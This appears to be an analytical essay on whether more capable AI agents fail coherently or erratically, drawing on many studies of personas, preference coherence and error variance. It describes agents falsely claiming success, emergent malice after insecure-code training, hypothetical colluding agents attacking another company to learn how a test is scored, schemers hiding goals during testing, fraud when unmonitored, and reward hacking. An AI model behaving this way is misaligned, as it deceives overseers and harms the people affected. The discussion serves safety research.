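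Bands and pass rates can't show whether an agent makes the same mistake each time. An agent might fail an accounting task by using the wrong tax rate in one run and deleting a spreadsheet in the next. Both runs would count as the same result, but a company trying to prevent them would have two separate problems. To find out how systematic agents' failures are, researchers would have to compare the work from different runs, using the same tasks for weaker and stronger agents.

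### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Most of these benchmarks give an agent one clear goal and no reason to abandon it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) instead tested whether agents would keep to an explicit goal when later pressured toward competing goals over a long simulation. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns in the earlier text as that text got longer.

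Such drift can be systematic rather than random. An agent that always gives in to the same pressure after the same number of steps has poor goal persistence, but it fails the same way in every run.

Rabanser and colleagues provide newer evidence from airline customer-service tasks, in which simulated customers sometimes asked for things the airline's policy forbids. The agents had to refuse unauthorized changes, check identities and resist attempts to get around the rules. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company broke them least. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which looks more like poor arithmetic than a growing tendency to ignore the policy. Another AI model judged the violations, so some judgments may be wrong.

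An agent can also give up on a goal by saying it has finished when it hasn't. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' final messages with an independent regrading of their work on 97 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely claimed success 55 times, compared with 4 times for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5 did so 17 times and Opus 5.5 did so 6 times. The newer Opus model therefore reported its work more accurately, even though its results had varied more between runs. The researchers don't assume that the agents knew their claims were false.

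In long simulations, an agent can do well on average and still fail in some runs. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered.

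The breakdowns showed no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up, though this was an obvious possible cause because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In these early-2025 models, the same agent could keep going for months of simulated time in one run and lose track of its purpose in another, with the same business and instructions.

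## Which entity is supposed to be coherent

When a model runs one simulated vending-machine business well and ruins the next, we could call it one erratic agent, or we could say it produced a competent manager and then a confused one. Coherence theorems constrain an agent's choices, but they don't specify which choices belong to the same agent. With a language model, there are at least four candidates for the agent: the computation that produces a single token, the character the model presents, the trained model with every character it can present, and a larger system in which many copies of the model work together.

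Suppose the shopkeeper asks a language model to write a fake customer review. By default the model takes on the persona of a helpful assistant, who always declines. If the prompt describes an unscrupulous publicist instead, the model takes on that persona and always agrees. Each persona is consistent, but the model isn't, because whether it writes the review depends on which persona it has taken on.

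The choice of entity changes the measurements. Suppose that declining is the correct answer and that the shopkeeper uses each persona in half of the runs:

| Entity | Runs that decline | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 100% | 0 | 0 | none, since it makes no errors |
| Publicist | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the shopkeeper used the publicist in only one run out of ten, the model's error-incoherence would rise to 0.9, even though neither persona had changed.

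### A single forward pass

The smallest candidate is one forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch considers single passes and the hardware that runs them the only two plausible candidates for consciousness in language models. He argues that successive passes share little besides the transcript and the model's weights, so the character that seems to last through a conversation is an illusion.

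A goal at this level would be something in the computation that favors one continuation over another because of what that continuation leads to. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something similar in two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a utility for every task from its choices. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

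The researchers also tested whether this activity affects the choice. When they strengthened the pattern on the first task's tokens and weakened it on the second's, Gemma chose the first task about 99 percent of the time. When they did the opposite, it chose the first task about 1 percent of the time. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

A single pass can't contradict itself, because it produces only one set of probabilities. But the persona can be inconsistent even if the pass is perfectly repeatable. If the first pass after the shopkeeper's request always gave refusal a 60 percent chance and acceptance a 40 percent chance, the assistant would decline in some runs and accept in others. Conversely, the assistant could decline every time even if the passes produced different words.

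Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that forward passes share much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers has eight channels that carry information forward from every earlier token. After 100 tokens, the next prediction can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections. Some of these connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

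Omohundro predicted that agents would gather resources and resist being unplugged. Doing either takes many steps, and a single forward pass of a language model ends after one token. That is a good reason to look for goals in something larger than a pass.

### The persona

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a part. A model trained on novels, screenplays and interviews can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, a rejected lover or a rogue AI would. The paper compares the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because the model starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

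Their example is the guessing game 20 questions, in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then questions it. The chatbot can play without picking an object. It only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones and, at the end, name an object that fits them all. If the player reruns the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A persona's statements about its goals could likewise be consistent without the persona having any fixed goal.

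The assistant may be more settled than the underlying model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn many characters by predicting text, and that developers' later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals and beliefs, as we do with a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the model itself has any.

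If a goal is something the character wants, researchers can measure it by setting up a persona and offering it choices. Gilg and colleagues did this with seven personas, including the Assistant and an evil one. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. Exactly opposite preferences would have given −1, so the two personas were much further from being opposites than the shopkeeper's assistant and publicist are.

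The personas partly share internal machinery. The probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than the −0.15 from using the Assistant's utilities as the prediction. The probe's ratings also changed with the persona. In Gemma, the probe rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones when the model played the Assistant, but 1.15 points below them when it played the evil persona.

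This sharing has limits. When the researchers turned Qwen into a sadistic character through further training rather than a prompt, probes did not transfer between that character and the Assistant. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. If so, each persona could become more consistent with scale while the model as a whole did not. But two models from different developers can't establish a trend.

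A shift in persona can also make very different failures systematic. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code. Versions trained on secure code gave no such answers. Marks and colleagues argue that a character who would slip security flaws into someone's program is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change doesn't occur.

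This matters for the hot mess hypothesis because researchers normally measure error-incoherence one task at a time. A single malicious character would explain bad code, bad medical advice and praise for a dictator, but these look like unrelated errors when each is scored separately.

Personas can also contradict themselves. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They attribute this to a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, and compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. On this account, the model portrayed a knowledgeable assistant badly, so the contradiction is weak evidence about what the Assistant wants.

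A persona can also fade during a conversation. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, questions about a model's own experience gradually moved Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant and toward a character that claims to be conscious. The experimenters then altered the stored internal activity from the model's earlier replies, without changing the text of the conversation, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a language model every time, whereas without the alteration it had always called itself a "ghost in the machine". The experiment was small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model draws on its earlier internal states as well as the text of the conversation.

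Prompting a model to play a character doesn't always replace the assistant with that character. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character complies. If the shopkeeper's publicist refused to write a fake review, the shopkeeper might still be talking to the assistant playing a role.

### The trained model

Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any goals of its own, even simulated ones. On their view, neither the assistant nor the publicist is its true voice. We could still call the model consistent, because it always writes what the current character would write. But this is only a rule for continuing text, and it doesn't give the model a preference about whether the fake review exists.

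Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also thinks that users are talking to something other than the model. He identifies it as a thread, which is a single conversation together with its memory. A thread can continue even when a company's software passes the conversation from one model to another. He attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the thread, meaning that it behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model partly because its behavior varies too wildly between contexts to fit any coherent description.

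On Chalmers's view, the shopkeeper's two conversations would involve two entities that disagree. If the publicist took over halfway through one conversation, a single entity would have changed its mind. Beckmann and Butlin consider the possibility that this conversation would instead contain two minds, one after the other. They argue against it by citing Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually think of him as one person who changed. The publicist would likewise keep access to everything the assistant had said and to the internal states behind it.

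The alternative makes each mind more coherent by making it shorter-lived. If we took this far enough, any behavior would look coherent, because we could assign every contradiction to a new entity. To avoid this, we need independent evidence that a persona is real, such as the same character reappearing in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find the most evidence of this kind for the assistant and the evil persona.

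A trained model might also have a goal that none of its personas shares. Marks and colleagues imagine a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that selects the persona. A model trained to keep shopkeepers subscribed, for example, could learn to present the assistant to shopkeepers who disapprove of fake reviews and the publicist to those who want them. Neither persona cares about subscriptions, but the switching consistently helps keep shopkeepers subscribed. The disagreement between the personas would then be a sign that the model as a whole is coherent.

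Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty. A model has one persona, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch from Alice to Bob whenever someone asks. Bob doesn't know what happened, and Alice never answers the question, so the model misleads people without either persona lying.

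Researchers disagree about how much of this independent agency models have. One extreme view is that the model is an alien creature, nicknamed the shoggoth, that plays the assistant for its own reasons. The opposite view is that it is more like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave it a user message in which a coin flip decided whether the model would get a harmless probability problem (heads) or a request for help with poisoning a city's water (tails). The message broke off just before the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of this test, it tended to favor the result that led to the task it preferred. Before its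 assistant training, the same model usually gave both results about the same chance.

The model was writing the user's words in this test, so its preferences weren't confined to the Assistant's lines. This might mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect whatever the model writes. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one. So there is little evidence so far that a whole model has a goal of its own. Marks and colleagues warn that this could change if developers greatly expand the training that follows text prediction, because models would have more opportunity to learn goals that don't come from any character.

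Most tests of preference coherence leave the model in its default persona, so the finding that more capable models have fewer preference cycles is mainly about the assistant. Chawla and colleagues found that a model's choices can reflect several rankings even when nobody asks it to change character. To learn whether whole models are becoming more consistent, researchers would have to test the same set of personas in weaker and stronger models, and measure how consistent each persona is and how much the personas agree.

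### Many instances working together

Companies also run several copies of a model together, with tools and a shared memory. A goal of the whole system would be a result it keeps producing. The goal might appear in the system's instructions, or only in the way its parts pass work to one another. Researchers can look for it by comparing what the system achieves with each part's goal.

For example, the shopkeeper could have the assistant answer customers and the publicist run the marketing. If the assistant declines to write fake reviews but forwards those requests to the publicist, the system always writes the fake review, even though its parts disagree. If the assistant instead deletes every fake review the publicist posts, both personas are as consistent as before, but the system keeps undoing its own work.

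Groups of animals can be more consistent than their members. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) had ants choose between nest sites. Adding a third, inferior site changed single ants' preferences between the first two, but not whole colonies' preferences. Only the colonies therefore satisfied the condition that Buchanan and Foster tested with investment funds.

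A likely reason is that few ants in a colony compare several sites. Most visit only one, and the colony's choice depends on how strongly the ants at each site recruit others. Dividing the work this way means most ants never make the comparison that misleads them, whereas averaging several ants' answers would keep any bias they all shared.

A group can also be inconsistent when each of its members is consistent, just as a model that switches between consistent rankings can have a preference cycle. If the shopkeeper's assistant, publicist and stock clerk voted on review requests, the majority could prefer declining to asking the owner, asking to accepting, and accepting to declining, even if each member's ranking was consistent. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

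Whether a group is coherent therefore depends heavily on its rules. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the rules of human organizations may direct many people toward one goal more coherently than those people could alone. If so, he thought, AI researchers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make individual models more powerful.

Early frameworks of this kind often failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures of several such systems into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what kind of username the app required, and the supervisor didn't ask. The two kept exchanging messages until the task failed. Better models may communicate more reliably, but a badly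 designed system can still give capable agents conflicting jobs.

Agents might also start working together without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another, but the agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them join an attack on another company's computers to find out how the test is scored.

These agents would be working together toward an aim that nobody had assigned to them as a group. That wouldn't show that the underlying model had a lasting goal, because all the agents would be taking the same kind of test and each would have a use for information about the scoring. The shared aim might disappear when the test ended.

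The example also suggests why testing agents one at a time may not be enough. Suppose each agent had a 1 percent chance of attacking when it worked alone. If the agents acted independently, about 10 of the 1,000 would attack, and an attack by 600 would be practically impossible. Once agents can read each other's messages, one agent's decision can influence hundreds of others, so an error that is rare in isolated agents can become common in the group. To explain why the other 400 didn't attack, investigators would need to know what those agents had read. If they had seen the same messages as the 600, the difference might come from chance or their individual tasks. If they hadn't, the messages would be the more likely explanation.

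## How preferences can become more consistent while errors become less so

As language models become more capable, their choices contain fewer preference cycles, but on the hardest questions the share of their errors that changes from run to run stays level or rises. Both trends could hold because the studies use tasks of different lengths, measure different things, or combine repeated answers differently, or because a model's stated preferences don't affect its work at all.

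### Short choices and long tasks

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of options by replying with a single letter. Hägele and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 32,000 tokens before answering a science question, and the OpenAI models up to 100,000. The second test gives a model many more chances to go wrong.

Suppose a weaker model makes a fatal error in 1 percent of its steps, however long the task. It will finish a 50-step task in 0.99⁵⁰ = 61 percent of runs. A stronger model that makes half as many errors per step will finish the same task in 0.995⁵⁰ = 78 percent of runs. But if people give it a 200-step task, it will finish in only 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37 percent. The stronger model is less likely to err at each step, but its runs diverge more on the longer task because more of them contain an error that can send them in a different direction.

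The same improvement makes preferences more consistent. If each forced choice counts as one step, halving the slip rate reduces the share of three-option sets with a preference cycle from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Slips alone can't explain why error-incoherence rises with length, though. On a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so the stronger model's score would fall from 0.78 to 0.37 as the task grew from 50 steps to 200. For the score to rise, the short tasks must also contain errors that repeat. Suppose both models always fail 10 percent of tasks, perhaps because they lack a fact, and fail the rest only through slips:

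| Steps in each task | Weaker model's error-incoherence | Stronger model's error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

On 5-step tasks, slips are rare and the missing facts cause most failures, especially for the stronger model. On longer tasks, slips cause most failures, and the stronger model is more likely to succeed on a second attempt. Its score is therefore lower than the weaker model's on short tasks and higher on long ones. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern on easy and hard questions. The scores rise with task length at first, then fall at 200 steps because both models fail most of their runs. Hägele and colleagues don't report this reversal for language models. Their tasks may not have been hard enough to produce it, or the assumption of a constant slip rate may be wrong.

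In this example, the damage comes from steps that depend on one another rather than from the amount of text. This fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that the GPT-5.4 models' preferences became more orderly when the models reasoned before each choice. If writing more text were enough to make answers inconsistent, reasoning should have had the opposite effect.

Short questions don't guarantee stable answers. The disconnection question that Claude Sonnet 4 answered erratically had only two options, although the model reasoned before answering and the question was an extreme case. Task length is still a plausible explanation, but these studies can't isolate its effect because the preference tests and the error tests also differ in their questions, models and scoring.

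### How the same answers can show both trends

Researchers can measure preference coherence without a correct answer to compare against. Error-incoherence is a share of a model's total error, and that total shrinks as the model improves. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions, even when researchers calculate both from the same answers.

Suppose researchers repeatedly ask two models which of two cities has more people. Tokyo has more people than Paris, and Paris has more than Oslo.

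| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Tokyo over Paris | 10% | 90% |
| Picks Paris over Oslo | 10% | 90% |
| Picks Tokyo over Oslo | 90% | 90% |
| Sets of three answers that form a cycle | 73% | 9% |
| Total variance | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Total error | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The weaker model usually puts Paris above Tokyo, Oslo above Paris and Tokyo above Oslo, so its preferences form a cycle. Two of those answers are mistakes that it repeats in most runs. The stronger model no longer repeats them, so its answers usually fit one ranking, and its remaining errors are occasional and random. The two models have the same variance, but variance accounts for 90 percent of the stronger model's error, compared with 14 percent of the weaker model's.

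This explanation has the best support of the four. The arithmetic shows that the effect it describes is possible, and Graham and colleagues' reanalysis of the original data suggests that it occurs.

However, longer attempts at the same questions had more incoherent errors than shorter ones despite being about as accurate, so a shrinking total error can't explain that difference.

### What averaging and sampling settings hide

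A preference test and an error test can also treat the same variation differently. Suppose a model accepts disconnection in 15 of 30 runs and resists it in the rest. In a preference test, researchers would pool the answers and record a 50 percent preference, which can be stable even though the runs disagree. This looks like indifference and fits easily into a coherent ranking. In a safety test where accepting is the correct answer, they would record an error-incoherence of 0.5.

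Sampling settings can remove disagreement between repeated answers before anyone averages them. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and a temperature of 0 removes the randomness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used a temperature of 0 to measure preferences but 1.0 when the same models wrote essays. Ajayi and colleagues also used 0 for preferences, while Hägele and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at 0.6.

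Sampling temperature could make a large difference to how consistent a model's preferences appear. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but gives the preferred option only a 60 percent chance in each comparison. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the preferred option and never produces a cycle. If it samples from those probabilities instead, 24 percent of its sets of three answers form cycles, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

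Ajayi and colleagues show that a trend can fit a model's choices well even when many of them are inconsistent. They fitted a trend to 80 percent of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. Given one case where the model chose the improved statement and one where it didn't, the trend gave the first a higher score about 92 percent of the time. The figure fell to 66 percent when they shuffled the order of the versions, so the trend was real, even though many comparisons broke the order somewhere. The trend also predicted choices fairly well for an early version of GLM-4.5, which had learned only to predict text, although just 10.1 percent of that model's comparisons stayed in order.

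The models in that study were inconsistent mainly across different versions of a statement, not across repeated runs. When a question was repeated, they usually chose a given option nearly every time or almost never. A temperature of 0 should produce some of this consistency, so the study can't show how much the choices would vary in ordinary use.

Pooling can therefore make preferences look more consistent than the individual answers are. This is only a possible explanation for why preferences become more consistent as models become more capable, because option order affected larger models less, so pooling hid less inconsistency in their answers.

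### When a preferred outcome doesn't improve the work

A model's ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on what it does. If so, there would be no reason to expect steadier preferences to make its errors steadier. Zhou and Ackerman tested for such influence by offering to reward models for good writing with outcomes they had ranked highly.

The researchers used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three involved saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth involved political policies. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each model and domain, then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the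 time on average, and at least 88.9 percent of the time for every model in every domain. The rankings were also internally consistent, since saving more members of a group almost always ranked above saving fewer.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident reports, and English translations of Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

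The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs. Leaving out ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt:

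- When they added a plea for maximum effort, the resulting piece won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations.
- When they called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 10 combinations.
- When success would fund something harmful, the piece won only 40.5 percent of the time against one written with no outcome on offer. The researchers had already removed refusals.

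The plea for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

The researchers also checked whether the rewards were too weak. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce more wins, although the 10 percent of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3 percent. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The preferred outcomes also didn't beat the ordinary prompt. The plea for effort had easily beaten that prompt, so the models had room to improve. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 percent with a preferred outcome on offer, 59.5 percent with a less preferred one and 57.3 percent with none.

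Zhou and Ackerman present strong evidence that a coherent ranking needn't act as an incentive, but the ranking could still influence behavior in other ways. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for a charity she admires and one she considers pointless, yet give her own money only to the first. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. However, the results for harmful outcomes show that what a model's success would lead to can affect its work. The cause may be a strong aversion, or training to refuse harmful requests may weaken the writing even when the model doesn't refuse.

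Standard questions may also miss the preferences that guide action. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games that set private gain against a shared benefit, such as preserving a common resource. They used persona prompts to give the models 24 sets of priorities, and measured the models' preferences with 15 established tests from behavioral economics.

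Their method separates what an agent values from how well it acts on those values. An agent that takes too many fish from a shared lake might not care about the other players, or it might care but plan only one turn ahead. The researchers estimated both the agent's priorities and its tendencies to plan too few turns ahead, repeat its last move or choose at random.

The preferences measured by the standard tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games. But when Abels and colleagues fitted their method to a model's behavior in one game, it had some power to predict the same model's choices in the others. They take this as a sign that the models' choices reflect meaningful preferences that the standard tests can miss. If so, a more consistent ranking fitted to forced choices might not show whether the preferences behind a model's actions had also become more consistent.

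There is therefore good evidence that AI systems' stated preferences can differ from their behavior. This gap may explain why preferences become more consistent while errors become less so, but that is less certain because Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure how the gap changes with capability.

### One experiment to separate the explanations

So far, the two trends come from separate studies of different sets of models. Researchers could take both measures from the same models to find out how much each explanation contributes.

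Researchers could make 20 bundles of goods and ask models of several sizes two questions about every pair: which bundle costs more, and which the model would rather a user received. Both questions would come with the same list of prices, but only the first has a correct answer. Each bundle might have two items in a short version and 40 in a long version, so that the model had to do much more work before choosing. There are 190 pairs, so asking both questions about both versions, in both orders and 30 times each, would take 45,600 answers per model. The researchers would use the same temperature throughout and keep every answer separate.

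They would then compare models at similar accuracy and reasoning length. Finally, they would give each model a budget in a simulated shop and see whether it bought the bundles it had said it preferred. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Task length | Long lists produce more preference cycles at every model size |
| What the measures count | On the price questions, cycles fall with size while error-incoherence rises, but the rise disappears at matched accuracy |
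| Averaging | Large models' separate answers still form many cycles, while their averaged answers form almost none |
| Disconnection | Large models rank the bundles consistently, but the ranking doesn't predict what they buy |

More than one prediction could come true, so it would be useful to measure how much of the difference between the trends disappears when researchers remove each possible cause.

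A small model would probably make more mistakes on the long lists. Giving it shorter lists would match the models on accuracy, but the lists would then differ in length. The researchers could instead keep the lists equally long and vary the gap between the two totals, since bundles that cost $400 and $600 are easier to tell apart than bundles that cost $400 and $410.

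## Whether an inconsistent but capable AI is less dangerous

Hägele and colleagues expect failures that come mostly from variance to resemble industrial accidents, and failures that come mostly from bias to resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein similarly thought in 2023 that an AI that narrowly pursued the wrong goal could threaten human survival, while one with no consistent goal posed risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. His critics reply that inconsistency protects people much less than he suggests.

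### Why scattered failures might be safer

One reason for optimism is that the makers of an erratic system should get plenty of warning from seeing it misbehave throughout development, though only about failures common enough to turn up in tests. If a system does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000, the chance of catching it in 3,000 test runs is about 26 percent. If a million customers each used the system once, it would happen about 100 times.

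Scattered failures are also less likely to combine into a plan. Suppose a harmful project needs five separate runs of an AI system, and each run pursues one of ten unwanted goals at random. The chance that all five pursue the same goal is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If every run had the same fixed goal, all five would work together. Replying to critics in 2026, Sohl-Dickstein said that if a model's errors come mostly from variance, any unintended goal it pursues won't stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

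This protection disappears if an agent can finish the project in a single run. One bad run in ten might then be enough, and agents with longer time horizons can finish larger projects in one run. Error-incoherence compares the results of different runs, so it doesn't measure whether an agent that has picked a bad goal will keep to it until the end of a run.

The comparison with industrial accidents can also mislead, because many accidents have causes that repeat. A valve fitted backward fails every time someone opens it. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Every run with those instructions began with the same false information.

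Random errors can also do more damage as a system does more work. Suppose an agent places $100 orders and is typically off by $10 in either direction. Over 100 orders, the errors partly cancel, leaving a typical net error of $100, or 1 percent of spending. Over 10,000 orders, the typical net error grows to $1,000, though that is only 0.1 percent of spending. One critic of Sohl-Dickstein's essay compared this to an insurer that takes on more contracts and faces bigger worst-case losses, even though its results become steadier as a percentage.

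### How effectiveness can rise while coherence falls

Sohl-Dickstein's formula multiplies a system's raw capability by the fraction it applies coherently, so a less coherent system can be more effective. Suppose an early system has a raw capability of 10 and applies 80 percent of it coherently, for an effective capability of 8. A later system has a raw capability of 100 and applies only 20 percent coherently, for an effective capability of 20. The later system is two and a half times as effective despite being much less coherent. The fraction would have to fall to 8 percent to cancel the gain in raw capability. Even if the fraction halved with every tenfold increase in raw capability, effective capability would grow fivefold each time.

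The later system's remaining 80 units of capability go into actions that don't serve its goal, and some of those actions may do harm.

Anyone arguing that growing incoherence makes AI safer would therefore have to show that coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in capability. The same critic doubted that anyone could calculate this, partly because estimates of a system's power may already account for how much incoherence weakens it. A test of what an AI system can accomplish does account for this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports such a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

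The Astra models succeeded despite any inconsistency. Their results already reflect that weakness, so lowering our estimate of their abilities to allow for it would count it twice. The test doesn't show that they could do the same to a real company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network.

Another reply to Sohl-Dickstein is that developers select for the product of capability and coherence. A system too incoherent to take over the world would therefore also struggle to compete in the market with more coherent systems, and might not survive training.

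### A messy agent against a weaker one

Critics also argue that a large enough advantage in power makes coherence almost irrelevant. One of them rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of an amoeba. By the amoeba's standards, humans are incoherent, because they have many conflicting goals while an amoeba does little except survive and reproduce. Yet people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing.

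This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI has to be supercoherent to be dangerous. It is weaker as a prediction, because amoebas never designed humans and can't retrain them or switch them off. People design AI systems and, at least at first, can do both. An erratic system may be more likely to reveal a problem while people still have that control. The amoeba comparison fits better if they lose it. Sohl-Dickstein has himself called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk, so he and his critics agree on more than the original essay suggests.

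### Rare failures can still be deliberate

The critic RobertM imagined a model with tiny bias and slightly less tiny variance, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that it wouldn't pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much better to have, because its bad behavior would be less likely to fit together across runs. He made an exception for a model whose developers had directly trained it toward a harmful goal.

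His reply is reasonable if the rare failures are independent flukes. But error-incoherence is high for rare failures of any kind. Suppose a system commits fraud whenever it notices that nobody is checking the accounts, which happens in one run out of 1,000. On a pass/fail test, its error-incoherence is 0.999. If researchers repeat only the runs in which nobody checks the accounts, the same system, with the same intention, commits fraud every time and its error-incoherence is 0.

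### When a deceptive system takes the test

RobertM also complained that the research nearly assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that behave well during testing and pursue a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer consistently causes a specific unwanted outcome, so its failures would appear as bias.

That is correct if the test leads the system to show the behavior. Suppose a schemer takes a 100-task test and makes an honest mistake on each task in 2 percent of runs. It never does anything deceptive during the test, so its error-incoherence is 0.98. Someone reading this score would take the schemer for a nearly harmless system with a few random faults.

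Now suppose researchers replace one of the tasks with one that makes the schemer act on its hidden goal in every run. The total variance is 99 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.94, and the total error is 99 × 0.02 + 1 = 2.98. The error-incoherence of the whole test is still 0.65, even though the test now includes the kind of task the researchers were looking for. They would notice it only by examining the results for each task separately.

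OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and advises readers to consider the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. This awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack a target it would leave alone if it thought the target was real.

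### Missing the objective and having the wrong one

Hägele and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. A model can fail to meet its training objective, or the objective can differ from what people intended. A more capable model can overcome the first kind but not the second.

For example, the shopkeeper wants an AI system to solve customers' problems, and trains it by rewarding every complaint that it marks as resolved. The system could earn the full reward by marking every complaint as resolved without reading it. Earning reward by exploiting a flaw like this is called reward hacking. The following figures are invented, and the total error is the variance plus the square of the two kinds of bias added together:

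| | Weaker system | Stronger system | System that meets the training objective perfectly |
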